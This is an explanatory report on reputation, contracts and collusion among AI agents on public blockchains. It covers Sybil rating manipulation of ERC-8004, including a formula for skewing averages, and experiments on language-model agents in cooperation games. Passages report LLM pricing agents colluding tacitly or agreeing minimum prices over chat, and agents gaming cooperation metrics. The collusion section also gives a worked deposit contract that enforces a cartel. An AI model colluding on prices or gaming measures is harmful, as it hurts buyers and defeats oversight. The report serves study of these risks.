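Of 173,473 registrations, only about 12,000 had a valid file that declared a service. The study's abstract calls these services live, but the count is based on the files' contents, so fewer may actually respond. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no file at all. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid, but tens of thousands of agents shared the same description of a trading agent. Only 0.9% of all registrations had both a fairly complete file and some activity by the owner after setup.

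Some of these entries have an innocent explanation. A developer may reserve a name before the agent is ready, and platforms register agents for their users. One account on Base, associated with the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

Other entries may be attempts to collect rewards. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey since updated, describes two patterns that inflate the count. In one, many wallets register what is really the same agent, which is consistent with farming airdrops (free tokens that projects hand out to early users). In the other, one wallet registers many agents. A limit on registrations per wallet would stop the second pattern but not the first.

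### Why the ratings say little

Xiong and colleagues found that the registry's scores were not comparable, were easy to distort and were rarely backed by evidence. Reviewers use the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, response times and revenue in dollars, so an average of the values has no clear meaning. Even under the single label "review" on Ethereum, the middle half of the values ranged from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

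The registry also accepts enormous values, so one rating can outweigh all the others. An attacker can move the average of n ratings from m to a target t by posting a single rating of (n + 1)t − nm. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

Capping each rating at 100 slows the attack but keeps it affordable. An agent with ten ratings and an average of 60 would need 30 fake ratings of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about 8 cents on Base. The median agent needed only one fake rating. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents, 259 times the cost of a fake rating there.

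Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each network included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Some reviewers might have been customers who left the evidence out, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for past payments. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of signed transfer that x402 uses, to any recipient. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service, but most ratings on Base probably did not come from paying customers.

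### How certain the Sybil findings are

Every new address needs some of the network's currency to pay fees, and the ledger shows which address sent the first payment. Xiong and colleagues traced these payments back to an original address and treated reviewers who shared one as Sybils, even if they were on different networks.

The method can flag innocent people, because an exchange may send funds to thousands of unrelated customers from one address, and a platform may pay the first fees of all its users. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they do not discuss exchange addresses or give an error rate. The method also misses a cheat who funds each address from a different source. The 90.6% figure for Base therefore measures shared funding, and the true share of Sybil reviewers could be higher or lower.

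For the largest groups, behaviour provides stronger evidence that the reviewers were not independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, one address funded 20 reviewers who posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never made another transaction.

Coordinated ratings are not necessarily fraudulent, since a monitoring service that tests thousands of agents from several addresses would also post similar ratings in bulk. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. Deliberate inflation is most plausible on Ethereum, where flagged ratings affected 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a declared service,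 the agents that customers are most likely to choose.

Using data up to 9 June 2026, OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that more active agents on Ethereum tended to have better reputations. This could mean that the ratings contain some information about quality. The pattern could also reflect the flagged praise for agents with a declared service.

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and incorporated the feedback into the paper, but report no resulting change to the registries. In the standard's defence, it was never presented as a source of finished scores. It makes ratings public in one format and leaves the scoring to other services. Its text includes a warning that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and its summary function requires the caller to name the reviewers to include. This division of labour is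 reasonable, but an agent that meets a stranger still has to know which reviewers to trust, and Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to assess reviewers did not yet exist.

### Four ways to make reputation harder to fake

Calculating reputation scores differently would help a little. Using the median would keep a single extreme rating from distorting a score, and a limit on ratings per reviewer would have restrained the address on Base that rated the same agent 1,181 times. But neither change stops someone who uses many addresses. The main remedies against such Sybil identities all sacrifice some privacy or openness.

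| Remedy | What limits a cheat | Cost in privacy | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings tied to proven payment | Money it cannot recover | Purchases become public | Users of free services cannot post ratings |
| Stake behind each identity | A deposit it can lose | Little | Agents need money to enter |
| Proof of a distinct person or company | The difficulty of getting another credential | The issuer may learn who runs an agent | The issuer can refuse people |
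| Trust weighted by one's own contacts | The need to win a real contact's trust | Contacts may become public | Newcomers without contacts are at a disadvantage |

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying every rating to a verified payment or task. The contract itself has to do the verification, because anyone can fill in the payment field. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a payment, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Escrow can also make verification difficult. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 referred to payments into one shared escrow contract, and the payment did not show which agent the money was for.

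Requiring proof of payment for each rating works much better against smears than against self-praise. A rival would have to buy something from an agent before rating it badly, and the agent would keep the money. But an agent that buys its own service through a second address gets its money back. In the fake x402 traffic described earlier, such payments cost one group about 0.02 cents each. To make self-praise expensive, the market would have to charge a fee on every sale or count only money that the seller demonstrably did not return.

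Publishing purchase records reveals who works with whom. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) warns that ERC-8004 creates a permanent public map of agents and their clients. Rivals could use it to see which research agents a company hires and when. Cryptography can let a customer prove that it paid without revealing which payment it made, but this is harder to build than a public receipt.

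A stake behind each identity exposes less about an agent's business. Unlike an entry fee, it is returned to an honest agent that leaves, so it can be much larger than 1.25 without costing that agent as much. But a refundable stake does not prevent whitewashing by itself, because a cheat can withdraw the money, drop its name and deposit the same sum under a new one. Somebody has to prove the misconduct before the withdrawal, which raises the same difficulties as checking work.

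ERC-8004 has no way to take a stake. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes adding penalties that remain on an agent's record even if the agent removes the link to the identity that incurred them. It also discounts short records, halving the score of an agent with one rating and giving full weight to an agent with 1,024 or more. This discount resembles the dues that newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model, but it works only if the ratings are genuine. At the median fee on Base, 1,024 fake ratings would cost about $2.76. *ERC-8259*, another draft, recommends combining stakes with statements from trusted issuers and a score based on behaviour.

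Proof of personhood counters whitewashing more directly by giving each person only one credential. An issuer might check a passport, scan an iris or rely on other people to vouch for someone. All of the person's agents would use that credential, so someone who cheated could not return under a new identity. This resembles the once-only identifiers that Friedman and Resnick considered. For companies, an entry in an official register can serve the same purpose, although one owner may set up several companies.

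The credential does not have to reveal a name. A program can combine its secret code with the name of a market to produce a pseudonym, and prove that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential. A person keeps the same pseudonym within a market, but nobody can link it to their pseudonym in another. The ACTA proposal would let agents prove personhood or an audit result in roughly this way. Privacy is limited because the issuer may keep the passport data. Separate pseudonyms also let a cheat make one fresh start in each market.

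People can also rent out their credentials. If someone will lend one for the equivalent of 0.5, a cheat can get a new identity for less than the 1.25 needed in the swap. Proof of personhood is therefore only as strong as people's reluctance to lend their only credential. They should be more reluctant if a penalty would also shut them out of other markets, but then someone whose credential is stolen would be shut out too.

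An agent can weight trust by its own contacts without an issuer. Suppose agent A trusts B with up to 5, and B trusts C with up to 3. A can then trust C with up to 3 through B. If C creates a thousand fake identities that praise one another, none of them can get more than 3 from A, because all trust must pass through the link between B and C. Such a score can avoid Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result because it starts from A, which also means that different agents give the same stranger different scores.

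If A treats the thousand identities separately, each could still owe it 3 at the same time, so A has to count all dealings that depend on the link between B and C against one limit of 3. A proposed Ethereum standard defines a format for statements of trust between agents and a method for checking a chain of them. Publishing these statements makes them easy to verify but reveals whom an agent does business with. An honest newcomer needs an introduction, which established agents may be slow to give to a competitor.

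The right safeguard depends on the size of the deal, and tiny purchases hardly need one. Requiring raters to have a verified payment is a sensible minimum for public ratings, since it at least makes dishonest bad ratings expensive. For larger jobs, a stake or a credential protects better, but both bring back some of the barriers that public networks were meant to remove.

### The same name, a different agent

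All these remedies try to connect a record to a lasting party, but the party behind an AI agent's name can change. The owner can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or sell the identity, sometimes within minutes. Under ERC-8004, a sale clears the agent's payment address, but the ratings stay with the identity token. A developer in the forum discussion *ERC-8004* objected that buyers of a rated agent have no guarantee of getting the same results.

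How much a change of model or owner matters depends on what a partner uses an agent's record for. A new model makes much of the record irrelevant for predicting the quality of the agent's reports, even if the owner is honest. It matters less for deterring cheating, because the owner still loses future business when the agent breaks a promise. A change of owner also weakens the deterrent. An agent that plans to leave the market can sell its good name to a cheat, who may outbid honest buyers if the name brings in a few large orders before anyone notices.

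The forum thread *ERC-8004* discusses tying each result from a checker to the person who authorised the agent, the limits of that permission and a fingerprint of the code that ran. A partner could then see, for example, that an agent's 500 good ratings belonged to an older version. According to the thread, the existing proposals do not prove which model ran. Proving this would require secure hardware or a cryptographic proof, with the costs and weaknesses already described. Many agents also run on a model rented from another company, which may update it without notice.

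Resetting the record after every change would be too strict. An honest agent that updated every five rounds and had to pay newcomers' dues of 1.25 each time would lose an average of 0.25 a round. Its owner might keep using an outdated or unsafe model to protect the agent's ratings. It would be better to keep one record of the owner's conduct, such as whether it pays and delivers, and another of each version's performance. The owner's record would carry over after an update, while the new version would start without quality ratings. A registry could also delay changes to an agent's file so that partners have time to notice them.

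Because AI agents can be copied, they have one advantage over people in establishing a reputation. If two agents provably run the same model with the same instructions, testing one provides evidence about the other. A new agent could therefore start with evidence of its competence, although its owner would still have to earn trust. A flaw found in one agent should also lower confidence in every copy, even if that copy has good ratings.

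## Experiments with language-model agents

The payoff calculations for escrow, contracts, stakes and reputation assume that an agent works out which action has the highest payoff and takes it. A language model may instead cooperate where theory predicts cheating, or break a contract even though it loses more than it gains. Researchers have therefore placed models in social dilemmas, added some of these mechanisms and recorded how the models behaved.

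### Before language models

Robert Axelrod ran the best-known early tests around 1980, tournaments in which submitted programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, did particularly well. Later researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program starts without a strategy and adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards it receives. In one-off dilemmas, these programs tend to learn to defect.

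The main study of contracts between learning agents is *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt and colleagues, 2024). Yocum and colleagues had already applied the approach in the video game Minecraft in 2023. According to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), the learning agents bargained only over a number in a contract whose form the researchers had fixed.

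A reinforcement learner is also built for one mechanism, so it is hard to say what "the same" agent would do under another. Researchers can give a language model the rules of any game in plain English, so they can compare mechanisms fairly using the same agent.

### How CoopEval works

Tewolde and colleagues made that comparison in the experimental part of *CoopEval*. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before answering.

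The models played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma has exactly the payoffs of the computing-time swap.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute 1. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally, so each contribution returns only 0.5 to the player who made it.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Equal prices pay both sellers that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other by 1, which drives both down to 2.
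- The trust game is the investment game described earlier, in which a partner can share the returns or keep them.

The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. They left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, so that a model could not simply repeat what textbooks recommend. Every combination of models played every game three times under each mechanism (except reputation, where partners changed constantly), making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

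Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, the chance of another round was the same, but players had new partners each round. One version showed a partner's own recent rounds. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, how their earlier partners had behaved, and so on. For mediation and contracts, each model wrote a proposal, and then all the players voted on the proposals. Each player could still refuse to delegate to the winning mediator or to accept the winning contract.

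### What the models did

On this table's scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The single-game figures are rescaled from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
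| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though it mostly kept its money in the public goods game. Earlier studies had attributed this kind of selfishness to reasoning models, but here the newer non-reasoning models were just as selfish.

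The differences between mechanisms are surprising because, by the theorem described earlier, quite simple strategies can produce full cooperation under nearly all of them. Contracts did best on average, but repetition beat them in the trust game and came close in the prisoner's dilemma. Contracts were far ahead in the public goods game, where a player has to deal with two others at once.

Mediation worked less well than contracts, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Once a contract was in force, the decision was easy because the payments usually made cooperation the better choice whatever the other agents did.

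The models wrote these contracts themselves, with mixed success. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case. In the trust game, Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. The vote offset much of this failure because the players needed only one good proposal. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

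A contract can also hinder cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues tested the stag hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating, for a payoff of 5, and neither gains by defecting while the other cooperates. With contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen each averaged 3.53, compared with 3.25 and 3.56, respectively, without any mechanism. Every other mechanism solved the problem for these two models. Weak models may have more difficulty with the extra rules of a contract than with the game itself.

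### When better-paid models spread

People who choose an agent will presumably drop one that earns little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and letting those with higher payoffs spread. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows with the exponential of 0.1 times its payoff. If one model consistently earns 0.5 more than another, the ratio between their shares rises by about 5% a step and reaches roughly 148 to 1 after 100 steps. In the simulation, the payoffs change as the shares do, because each model meets a different mix of partners.

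Without a mechanism, selection removed the models that sometimes cooperated, and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed models that defected or blundered, and the average rose to 0.99 or more. Models that did well in the mixed population did not always do well later. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest, because selection had removed the partners it did well with.

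This is encouraging for anyone who fears that competition will erode cooperation. But the simulation only changes the proportions of six existing models, so it cannot show whether a mechanism would withstand an agent built to exploit it. Tewolde and colleagues leave fine-tuned and specially equipped agents to later work. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) begins to address this gap by simulating a marketplace that includes attackers with optimised prompts.

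### Why reputation worked badly

Reputation, the mechanism that public registries of agents rely on, performed worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models averaged 1.41 when they saw a partner's record and 1.36 when they saw a fuller record, compared with 1.77 when they kept the same partner. In theory, an 80% chance of another round should easily be enough for cooperation in all three cases.

The models' reactions to the records explain part of this. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the last round, which is sensible punishment. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so an agent gained little by building a good reputation.

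Two other results contradict the theory. The models cooperated less with the fuller record, which should have helped them tell punishment from cheating. And when the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, the average payoff with the simpler record fell from 1.54 to 1.32, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long histories poorly, which would explain why shorter histories helped but not why the payoff fell.

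People may be better than language-model agents at indirect reciprocity. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues in which people gave more when a third person would repay them than when the recipient would. That experiment used a different game, so the comparison is rough.

If long records confuse a model, a single number might work better. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests a version of this idea by showing an agent only a score for how similar its partner is to itself, and reports that such signals can induce cooperation. On a public network, a trustworthy party would have to calculate the score, because a cheat would always claim to be similar. Reputation systems with an explicit rule about which conduct counts as good also still need to be compared with the other approaches.

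### Why some models earned more than an equal share

Under contracts, the two Gemini versions averaged 1.14 and 1.06, more than the payoff from full cooperation. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.83, Qwen 0.78, Claude 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. No other mechanism in the experiment produced an average above 1.

Contracts can do this because they move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which one player can take 1 for itself or give it up so that the other gets 10. Without a contract, it takes the 1. If the other player promises to pay 5 in return, both end up with 5, which is more than the first player could get in the original game. The terms affect how the gain is split, since a promise of 2 would also have changed the first player's choice but left the other player with 8.

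When a partner defects despite a contract with severe penalties, the honest player earns more than it would from cooperation, as with an oversized deposit in the swap. A model that writes or accepts such penalties can therefore profit from a partner that plays badly.

The biggest differences appeared in the public goods game, where full cooperation pays 1.5 each. Qwen averaged 1.78, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. The margin of error on Claude's figure is 0.62 over three runs, so one very bad contract could account for most of the shortfall. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a weakness that matters less once selection has reduced the shares of GPT-4o and Qwen. Against the final population, Claude's overall average was 0.80. For an owner, this risk is separate from being cheated, because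 the contract works as written but the agent has agreed to poor terms.

### Contracts on a coloured board

The models in *CoopEval* could do little more than choose between a few actions. Wyse and colleagues used a richer game, CT-Bench, in which players make promises that they are meant to keep several moves later. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips for the neutral squares. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for every chip left over, but gets nothing if it doesn't reach the goal.

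In the main version, players cannot hand over chips. They can only promise to pay for a later step by the other player, and they may break that promise. There are 80 boards:

- On 20 boards, each player can reach the goal alone.
- On 20 boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 boards, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue cannot.

Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models, pairing each model with a copy of itself. Without a contract, players left 32% of their promised payments unpaid, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The unpaid share ranged from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen model.

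The players could then negotiate a contract before the first move. In the first of three types, they agreed which squares each would pay for, and code carried out the payments. A player that could not pay when a payment came due scored zero. In the second, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model read the whole negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move. In the third, a player promised up to 20 of its own points if it reached the goal, and code made the transfer at the end.

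| Contract | Joint score as a share of the maximum | Both players reach the goal | Both do better than they could alone (unequal boards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Squares, with code | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Squares, with a judge model | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Points, with code | 78% | 62% | 10% |

Only the contracts for squares with code clearly changed the joint score, and nearly all of the gain came from three models. The smaller Qwen model's score rose from 52% to 82% of the maximum, the larger one's from 66% to 90%, and GPT-4.1's from 72% to 88%. Haiku and the two Llama models already scored between 84% and 97% without a contract, and their scores hardly changed.

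Both Llama models often made trades that brought them no benefit, although they were instructed to be selfish. This helps explain their high scores, since such trades raise the joint score when the partner is an identical copy, but a less generous partner could take advantage of them.

### Why agreements in ordinary language did worse

On the boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with code and only 46% with the judge model. A wrong ruling by the judge might seem the likely cause, but Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among 1,155 moves that it approved. (This count would not include moves that it wrongly refused.)

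The two types of agreement were about equally good. Both covered roughly 1.3 of the two squares each player needed, so players still had to make some extra deals during the game. With code they proposed an average of 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with the judge. When players turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract in their written reasoning 94% of the time with the judge and 74% with code. Players with the judge seem to have treated a vague agreement as if it covered everything they needed, whereas the list of squares in a code contract made the gap easier to see.

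Contracts were also less useful when chips changed hands immediately. In that version of the game, both players reached the goal 65% of the time without a contract and 71% with a code contract. We would expect this if contracts help mainly by securing promises that come due later.

### Unequal bargaining power

On the unequal boards, the contracts for squares with code raised Blue's average score by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. Helping the weaker player is a good result in itself, but Red can reach the goal without Blue, so a purely selfish Red has no reason to sign.

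Both players could have gained. Suppose Red can finish alone in six steps, which leaves it with 10 chips and 70 points, while Blue needs one red chip and would otherwise get nothing. If Red supplies the chip for one of Blue's steps and Blue supplies the chips for two of Red's, Red ends up with 11 chips and 75 points, and Blue with 9 chips and 65 points. Red benefits only if it changes its route to cross two blue squares. The models rarely planned the contract and the route together. They often fell back on an even exchange, and 49% of these contracts on unequal boards gave each player the same number of squares.

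The difference in power was much clearer when players negotiated over points. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player was promised any points by the other. Red also made the opening offer in every negotiation, and it secured about 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where neither player had an advantage. Ultimatums favored the stronger side, bringing Red an average of 7.4 more points than it promised in return. When GPT-4.1 could see the other player's position, Red's net gain on unequal boards was 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when it could not. An agent on a public ledger, where others can inspect its balance and past deals, may face the same disadvantage.

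The promised points are transferred only if the player that promised them reaches the goal. Even with contracts, both players did better than they could have alone on at most 10% of the unequal boards. When chips changed hands immediately, that share was 20% without a contract and 26% with contracts for points.

### Similar groups, different individuals

A simulated population can match real behaviour on average even when its members behave differently from real individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models with people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a large network. Each participant chose one action for all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and two defectors earned nothing.

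Cooperation levels varied widely among the nine models. The researchers chose a Llama 4 model for the detailed comparison because its average was closest to the human average, so part of the agreement between the two comes from that choice. Like the people, its agents cooperated less after the first rounds and then held steady.

On a regular grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The model's agents cooperated in 29% of rounds, with a standard deviation of 7 points. After an agent had defected, its neighbours' cooperation had the opposite effect on its next choice from the one seen in people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random improved some of the averages but did not correct the agents' reactions to their neighbours.

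This difference matters when setting a deposit or a fine, because a penalty works by influencing individual decisions. A deposit that is slightly too small will fail to deter some people in a group that varies widely, but it may fail to deter nearly all of a group of thousands of agents that run the same model and react almost identically. A simulation that matches only the group average would not reveal this risk.

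### Experiments with real money

No published experiment appears to have tested contracts, mediators or reputation among language-model agents with real money or on a live public network. Two real-money trials come close.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings in the company's Slack workspace, and no human approved the deals. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* (2026) reports that 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100, and that the agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. The company ran four versions of the market and honoured the deals from one of them. Stronger models got better terms. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, Claude Opus 4.5 earned sellers $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45, on deals that averaged about $22, and participants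 did not clearly notice when a weaker model represented them. The participants had little need of escrow, because they were colleagues who handed over goods in person, and anyone who refused to deliver would have had to explain it at work.

The other trial did use a blockchain. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' ether for 21 days in a restricted market. The study is about whether agents followed their users' instructions, not whether they cooperated. Its most relevant finding is that changes to the software around the model reduced made-up selling rules from 57% to 3% in tests. An agent that invents a rule may break a contract without gaining anything, and a deposit calculated from the profit of cheating does not prevent this.

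Observing deployed agents could also provide evidence, but there may not be much to observe. In interviews for *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), people who work with agents for decentralised finance described truly autonomous trading as rare.

### What carries over to public networks

Both contract experiments assumed nearly perfect enforcement. *CoopEval* applied each payment to the action a player had taken, and CT-Bench's judge only had to recognise squares on a small board, so neither needed an oracle that somebody could bribe. Agents may pursue a measurement instead of the goal it stands for. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* cites research by Gallego in which language-model agents exploited the definitions of cooperation measures without making the group better off.

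The mechanisms were also free to use, and *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing comparisons largely ignore their financial costs. In the prisoner's dilemma, players earned an average of 1.84 with contracts and 1.77 with repetition, so a contract that cost each player more than 0.07 a round would have been worse than repetition. In the public goods game, the advantage was about 0.27 on a payoff of at most 1.5, which leaves more room for fees and locked deposits.

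Reputation did poorly in *CoopEval* even though players could not change their names or create extra identities, and the records of their past actions were accurate. It would probably do worse on a real network, where most public ratings lack proof of a purchase, unless someone found a form of record that models use better.

The experiments used points instead of money, which matters less than it would with human subjects because an agent's money normally belongs to its owner. A more serious limitation is that the models were told to maximise their own score, which made a penalty directly relevant to their task. The experiments did not test agents with other priorities, such as finishing a job whatever the penalty.

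Newer models have since replaced all those tested. GPT-4o, the oldest in *CoopEval*, was the most willing to cooperate without a mechanism and the worst at using mediators and contracts. If that pattern continues, current models will write better contracts and keep them more reliably when doing so benefits them. They will probably also be better at finding terms that favour their own side and noticing when nobody can check whether they kept a promise.

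## Harm to outsiders and responsibility for agents

As agents get better at writing and keeping contracts, they can also use those contracts more effectively to harm people who never signed them. Price fixing is the clearest example, because it requires only a small change to the deposit contract for computing time.

### A deposit contract for a cartel

Suppose two agents sell the same data file to ten buyers a day. Each copy costs $1 to deliver, and a seller can charge $5 or $4. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal.

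| A's daily profit, then B's | B charges $5 | B charges $4 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $5 | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| A charges $4 | 30, 0 | 15, 15 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperate" means "charge $5". Without a contract, both sellers charge $4, which benefits the buyers. Suppose each seller locks a deposit of $16 and forfeits it to the other for charging less than $5. If B charges $5, A gets $20 by also charging $5 and $30 − $16 = $14 by undercutting. If B undercuts, A gets B's $16 deposit by charging $5 and $15 by undercutting too. Both sellers therefore charge $5. Each earns $5 more a day, and the buyers together pay $10 more.

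Outsiders can lose much more than the sellers gain. If two of the ten buyers would pay $4 but not $5, each seller sells four copies at the higher price and earns $16, $1 more than before. The same deposit still holds the cartel together. Eight buyers pay $8 more in total, and the other two go without a file they wanted.

The contract is also easier to enforce than the one for computing time. If the sales take place on the ledger, code can check the price there, so the contract needs no oracle.

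Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so a cartel member cannot sue another for undercutting it, and cartels often collapse when members cheat. A smart contract removes this weakness because the network runs it whether or not the agreement is legal. According to *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a literature review, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel argued in 2019 that smart contracts could record sales below the agreed price and punish them automatically, and that no member could change the terms afterwards. He considered this a bigger problem than pricing algorithms that learn to collude by themselves.

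Public networks also make cartels harder to maintain. A member can post a price of $5 and privately return $1 to the buyer, or undercut the cartel through a second address that never signed. A newcomer that charges $4.50 takes all ten buyers, so the cartel has to admit it. With five members, each earns $8 a day, while one that undercuts the rest by $1 earns $30, so the deposit has to exceed $22.

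### High prices without an agreement

Sellers may not need a contract to keep prices high. Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids agreements to fix prices, but a seller that watches its rival and decides on its own not to undercut it usually breaks no law. Economists call this behavior tacit collusion.

Pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price and updates the estimate after every round. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, the level at which no seller gains by changing its own price for a single round. If one undercut the other, prices stayed low for a while and then gradually returned to high levels.

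Sceptics replied that firms were unlikely to use such programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. Firms can use language models without that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), each firm handed its pricing to a separate model for 300 rounds. The agents saw all past prices and their own sales and profits. They were instructed to maximise long-term profit, with no suggestion that they should collude or avoid price wars, and no mention that the competitor was a computer.

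Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the emphasis on long-term profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a price cut could increase sales. To find out why, the researchers rewound some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, so reasoning about price wars at least partly caused the high prices. The main result also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

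In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market where high prices should be harder to sustain, because the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. They first tested seven older algorithms in all 28 pairings, including each with itself. After ten million rounds, prices were close to cost in 25 of them.

Bichler and colleagues found that language models set prices differently depending on the software around them. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and named one price each round kept prices high when they played against each other. Agents that received only a summary, and set a range of prices with probabilities every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. In some mixed pairs, one agent held a high price while the other regularly undercut it slightly, and both still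 charged well above cost. The researchers conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its instructions would miss an important cause of high prices. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

Speed makes this more serious. Bichler and colleagues found that older algorithms that learn only from their own profits needed 100,000 to 10 million rounds to reach competitive prices. If sellers changed their prices with every Ethereum block, that would take between two weeks and almost four years. At the same rate, the 300 rounds of Fish and colleagues' experiment would take an hour.

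Agents with a way to talk can collude openly. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices, although their only instruction was to maximise profit. Agents may divide a market instead of fixing prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which firms run by language models came to specialise in different products without communicating directly.

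### Are laboratory markets too simple?

These experiments mostly involve two similar sellers, a fixed set of products and no newcomers. Real markets are more complicated, so the results may exaggerate the danger. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this objection with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

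| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

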